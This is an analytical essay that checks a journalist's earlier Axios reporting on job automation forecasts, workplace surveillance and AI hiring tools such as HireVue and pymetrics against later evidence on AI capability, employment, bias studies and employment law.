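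Axios' *Jobs of the future aren't exempt from the pandemic recession* (2020) reported that in the second quarter of 2020, with the pandemic at its worst, the index fell 28.2% from the previous quarter and 3.1% from a year earlier. Those two figures imply that it had risen about 35% in the preceding three quarters and then lost all of that gain. Career counselors did worst, down 44% from a year earlier. Demand for physicians, health aides and cybersecurity staff grew, but that had a lot to do with the virus and remote work. Waddell's reading of the chart was better than its creator's, though a pandemic is an unusual recession, so this doesn't settle the matter.

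### The forecasts against the evidence

The Forum's forecast that machines would do 52% of work by 2025 was wrong, as its later reports show. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* for 2020, employers already expected slightly less than half by 2025. The 2023 edition estimated the machines' share at 34%, below the 42% once forecast for 2022, and moved the 42% forecast to 2027. In the 2025 edition, employers said that people working alone did 47% of tasks, technology alone did 22%, and the two together did 30%. The new category makes an exact comparison impossible, but even counting half of the shared work as done by machines brings their share to only 37%. All these numbers are employers' estimates, and the employers consistently expected to automate faster than they did.

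AI itself has improved much faster. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether this improvement comes in sudden jumps or gradually. They gave 41 language models more than 12,000 examples of written work from across the economy, and had people with experience of each job score the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager could use the work without edits.

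Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, and that newer models improved at short and long tasks alike. If progress came in crashing waves, models would do short tasks almost perfectly and fail at long ones until a new model suddenly mastered those too. In their results, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on one set of tasks succeeds about 53% of the time on tasks ten times as long. With the steeper decline that the research group METR found for software and research tasks, that rate would be about 34%. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, success rose from 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030.

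That should ease Wadhwa's fear of surprise a little, since workers can see a rising tide coming. The pace is also far quicker than the "30- to 40-year cycle" that the head of another MIT project described at a November 2020 event, according to Axios Future, which Waddell had left by then. The results also count against Noe's theory, because the models did slightly better on the written tasks of community and social service workers than on those of programmers.

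But the test removed most of the obstacles on Waddell's October list. Each prompt contained all the information a model needed, and nobody had to connect it to a company's files or deal with an annoyed customer. At an 80% success rate, the models could manage only tasks of about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues also stress that they measured capability, and that adoption could lag well behind. Axios covered an earlier version in *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, and said AI was not going to replace workers "en masse". The study doesn't show that either, because it measured tasks rather than jobs. Axios had also drawn a conclusion about jobs from a measure of tasks in 2019, when it presented the measure as a threat to jobs.

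Adoption has indeed been slower. A quarter of US business establishments now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's December article. The share was between 17% and 20% in the months to May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures are lower partly because the survey used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Counting businesses also understates the share of workers whose employers use AI, because large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

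The clearest sign of trouble is weak hiring. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The gap comes mostly from people who were never hired. High interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it. Whatever the cause, the gap makes the retraining plans of 2019 look misdirected, because the Forum estimated the cost of courses for people who lost a job and left out graduates who never got one.

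Layoffs have been modest by comparison. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Companies may be waiting for the recession that Waddell asked about, because they have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000. One weak month doesn't establish a recession, but if one follows, it will be the first since companies began using AI widely.

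## What did he report about AI in hiring and monitoring?

Employers also used new technology to watch their workers and choose new ones. On September 7, 2019, Waddell led a special edition of another Axios newsletter, *Axios AM Deep Dive*, on surveillance (Waddell, Snyder and Li, 2019). It covered school cameras and facial recognition, as well as workplace monitoring, which means collecting data on what workers do, say, write or feel on the job. The item on monitoring, which Axios also published separately as *What your office knows about you*, has no byline in the newsletter, but it is probably Waddell's because the other contributors' names appear on their own items.

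It covered five kinds of monitoring but hardly mentioned how employers might misread the results.

| What the employer collects | What the employer may infer | How that can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keystrokes, print jobs and screen recordings | Who is slacking or stealing company secrets | Thinking, or reading on paper, produces no keystrokes |
| Emails, scanned for emotional cues | Who may quit or sabotage the company | People grumble and joke without planning to leave |
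| Time at a desk, from cameras and sensors | Who is working hardest | A good salesperson may be out with customers |
| A vehicle's location and the way it is driven | Whether the driver is wasting time or driving badly | Avoiding a closed road looks like a detour |
| Customers' ratings of gig workers | Who does good work | A courier may lose stars because the restaurant was slow |

The email scanning is the most doubtful. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees plan to leave, a program that spots 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 135 people, 95 of whom have no plans to go. In the same edition, Waddell warned that reading emotions from faces and body movements rested on "shaky scientific evidence", but the item on offices had no such warning about emails. A 2021 report by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, called emotional tracking methods in general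 "scientifically unfounded".

Accurate data can mislead too. In The Nation's *These Workers Have a New Demand*, a UPS driver called Bill complained that a daily report listed everything he had done wrong, including wasting gas if he started the truck before fastening his seat belt. UPS had reason to care about seconds, since one minute per driver per day was worth $14.5 million a year to it. But a manager can learn very little about how good a driver Bill is from a few seconds of idling. Monitoring may also lead workers to focus on their scores. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, call-center staff ask confused callers needless questions to satisfy their monitoring software.

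### Could workers refuse?

Axios argued that all this data gave employers "sweeping power" over workers, who would find it hard to reject monitoring even if they knew about it. The short item didn't explain why, but a worker who refuses may lose a whole income, while the employer loses one worker. The employer also usually keeps the records, so the worker can't check them in a dispute over a missed target. The research group Data & Society found that many workers know their employers monitor them but don't know how much, or what happens to the data, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The retail and office workers whom New America interviewed similarly complained of having no say over new technology.

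Waddell's edition also gave the employers' side. Companies said they wanted to protect their secrets and deliver projects faster, and the freelancing site Upwork recorded screens to provide "proof of work". That could help a freelancer get paid by a client who has never met them, but freelancers have less choice about being recorded if clients will only hire people who agree to it. Refusing was probably easier in 2019, when jobs were plentiful, than it is now, when hiring is weak.

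### Does federal law set any limits?

In the item, Axios paraphrased Ifeoma Ajunwa, then a law professor at Cornell, as saying that no federal laws limit how people can be watched at work. Taken literally, this is wrong. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of calls, emails and other messages, and labor law bars employers from spying on workers' efforts to organize. Five months later, in *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2020), Ajunwa herself told Congress about two more limits, a law that forbids employers to collect workers' genetic information and another that restricts medical examinations.

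In practice she was nearly right. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* (Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, 2026) explains that the 1986 act has broad exceptions for messages on an employer's own systems and for interception in the ordinary course of business. The labor-law blog OnLabor notes that consent is another exception. Personal calls keep some protection, even on a company phone, according to the law firm DBL's *Workplace Monitoring Laws* (2026). But desk sensors and GPS units don't intercept messages, so the act does little about most of the practices on Axios's list.

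The Berkman Klein Center's *Ajunwa to Congress* (2020) quotes Ajunwa as saying, at the time of her testimony, that there were no federal laws to protect workers from "excessive surveillance". That claim is easier to defend than the Axios version, which lacks the word "excessive". Axios didn't quote her directly, so it isn't clear who left the word out. She may also have influenced the item's history of monitoring, which it traces back to private detectives in the 1850s. *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz, 2017) does the same in its opening lines.

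Courts have filled part of the gap, mostly by asking whether the monitoring was reasonable and whether workers knew about it, so an employer with a clear policy and a business reason will usually win. Adem and colleagues describe a 2010 Supreme Court case in which a city had read the texts on an employee's work pager. The Court allowed it because the search had a legitimate purpose and the city had a monitoring policy. The same year, New Jersey's highest court protected emails a woman had sent her lawyer from a company laptop, because her employer's policy was unclear.

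Axios added that only a few states, "like California and Connecticut", required employers to tell workers about monitoring. Connecticut is a good example, but California is doubtful. Fortune (2022) reported that a California lawmaker was still proposing disclosure rules in 2022, and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed them as a burden on small companies. California did, however, become the first state to ban employers from using algorithms to track rest breaks and from firing workers who miss unsafe quotas, in 2021, according to Knowledge at Wharton. New York State began requiring written notice of electronic monitoring in 2022.

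Federal protection against electronic monitoring at work has weakened. In *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman* (2026), a former Labor Department official under President Biden told Congress that the National Labor Relations Board's guidance on such monitoring had been withdrawn in 2025. The underlying law still protects organizing, but employers no longer have a clear warning about which kinds of monitoring might break it. A Senate bill, *S. 2440* (2023), would only have set up a task force on the subject. In an OECD survey that Goldman cited, 90% of American employers said they used software to manage workers, a category that includes scheduling as well as surveillance.

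### How monitoring changes behavior

The companion article, *How surveillance changes behavior*, is by Alison Snyder, then Axios's managing editor, not Waddell. The newsletter version credits her with the words "Alison writes". Snyder reported that monitoring can help with training and performance, but can also cause stress or make people chase one goal at the expense of others.

Tara Behrend, a psychologist then at George Washington University, explained to her why monitoring can backfire. Workers and employers feel they owe each other something, and monitoring without a clear purpose can look like a breach of that understanding. Some workers then try to regain control by making less effort or by not helping to train a new colleague. Managers may respond with more monitoring, a cycle that Curtis Chan and Michel Anteby's 2018 study of airport security workers suggested.

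In a poll for the article, 62% of workers said it was appropriate for employers to routinely monitor staff with technology, and 48% said they would change their behavior if they knew they were being monitored. SurveyMonkey questioned 3,454 employed adults online in August 2019, with an estimated error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The 48% is hard to interpret because it includes both people who would work harder and people who would just look busier. Behrend added that people's answers might depend on what data was collected, since they may feel differently about an employer measuring their sweat than about one reading their work emails.

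### Scanning applicants' old posts

Waddell seems to have written much less about hiring algorithms, which rank, score or reject job applicants. His main piece was *"Extreme vetting" for hiring* (2018), which the November 2 edition of Axios Future credits to him. It covered two companies that used AI to search people's social media for racist, violent or otherwise objectionable posts. Fama did this for about 100 large employers and sent them links to what it found. Predictim, a service for parents that was then a month old, gave babysitters risk scores from 1 to 5, including one for "bad attitude".

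The difference matters because an employer can read a linked post and decide that it was a joke. Fama's chief executive, Ben Mones, told CNN (2019), "We do not score, there's no thumbs up or down." Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Waddell that computers "just don't get context". The law firm Fisher Phillips similarly warns employers about slang, sarcasm and memes.

Waddell reported that Predictim had run about 300 scans and rated 10% of them, or roughly 30 babysitters, moderately risky or worse. He did not report whether any of the 30 had done anything wrong, which a parent would need to know. TechSpot's *Babysitter vetting firm Predictim* reported that Twitter had cut off the company's access to its data within weeks.

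He was also too easy on the companies about bias. He wrote that an AI program tested by Amazon had learned to favor men, and that Fama and Predictim avoided this by withholding race and gender from their training data. But Amazon's program could identify women without being given their gender. In her testimony, Ajunwa cited reports that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women's colleges. Social media posts contain many similar clues.

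Waddell returned to the question in *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), the lead story of his Saturday edition of December 14. It divided reformers into "bias-fixers", who thought better mathematics could remove prejudice from AI, and "bias-blockers", who thought some decisions shouldn't involve AI at all. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, had argued that discrimination by an algorithm was easier to discover and fix than discrimination by people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called systems that claimed to predict job performance "snake oil", because nobody can predict the future. Hiring was only one of several examples in the piece, but both arguments apply to it. Narayanan's would apply even to an unbiased program, because such a program could still fail to predict how well someone would do the job.

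### How HireVue scored an interview

In the October 26, 2019 edition of Axios Future, Waddell recommended a Washington Post investigation of HireVue, whose software had assessed more than a million job seekers. Drew Harwell's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019) explains how the scoring worked. An employer's current staff, from the best to the worst, first took the test, and HireVue compared their responses with their performance at work, such as whether they met their sales quotas. Applicants then spent about half an hour answering half a dozen questions on camera, which could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29% of the score, and words and tone of voice made up the rest. The software sorted applicants into high, medium and low groups by how much they resembled the successful employees, but nobody told applicants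 their scores.

HireVue argued that human interviewers are worse than its system. Its technology chief, Loren Larsen, said that people reject applicants for their shoes or how they tuck in their shirts, and that algorithms remove most of that. Unilever credited the system with raising "diversity hires" by about 16%, and Hilton said its average hiring time fell from six weeks to five days. Unilever's figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the scoring caused the increase. Video interviews also let more people apply, which could have had the same effect.

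Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who had led a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expressions, replied that software can tell a smile from a frown but not what either one means, since people also scowl when they are concentrating. Luke Stark, a researcher at Microsoft, worried that each new hire would resemble the last. If a call center's best agents happen to share an accent, the program may learn to reward it. Larsen said HireVue tested for bias and had trained its software on faces from many countries. That addresses Stark's concern better than Barrett's, because a bias test compares how groups score and can't show that a frown predicts bad service.

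Employers could still overrule the software, but Hilton's head of recruitment said recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the applicants it ranked highly. A week before recommending Harwell's article, Waddell wrote in Axios Future about automation bias, the tendency of busy or trusting people to approve whatever a program suggests. He listed employment decisions among those at risk.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analyzing faces, as Kahn (2021) reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*. The company said an audit had found no bias in its software, but its chief executive acknowledged the public outcry, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

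### Hiring algorithms in 2026

The best evidence on bias now comes from a different kind of test, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play games. Stanford researchers followed 3.4 million people who made 4 million applications to about 150 employers, all of which used pymetrics, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The researchers applied a federal rule of thumb that treats a hiring step as suspect if one group passes at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group. About one in ten positions fell short of that standard for Black applicants and one in twenty for Asian applicants, eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports. Those positions drew many applications, and 26% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them.

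General reports in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* that earlier audits missed this because they combined the results for all jobs. Suppose an employer has two openings, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For the first, the software passes 50 Black and 80 white applicants, and for the second, 80 Black and 50 white. The software looks fair overall because each group has 130 passes, but both jobs fail the four-fifths test. This is a problem for laws that rely on audits, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023.

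The Stanford team also found that applicants to several jobs were more likely to get a "do not recommend" for all of them than if the companies had decided independently (Stanford University, 2026). Ajunwa had warned Congress in 2020 that applicants could be "algorithmically blackballed", but she expected this to happen because their data would follow them between employers. The study shows that it can happen just because many employers use similar software. The study also supports Mullainathan, since such patterns would be very hard to find in the private judgments of recruiters at 150 companies.

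Goldman told Congress that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had dismissed every complaint based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it hurts one group more than others. Employers can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it. Applicants can still sue, but they need statistics, and Ajunwa testified that records of applicants the software rejects are typically lost.

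States have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2020, Illinois has required employers to explain AI video interviews to applicants and get their consent. A broader Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026.

Two lawsuits could matter more, because they target the companies that make the software. Fortune (2025) reported that one accuses Workday of discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue their age claims together, without deciding whether the software had discriminated. The other, filed in January 2026 against Eightfold, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to see and correct reports about them. If it succeeds, applicants could find out how a program had scored them. HireVue's technology chief told Harwell in 2019 that this was "not relevant".
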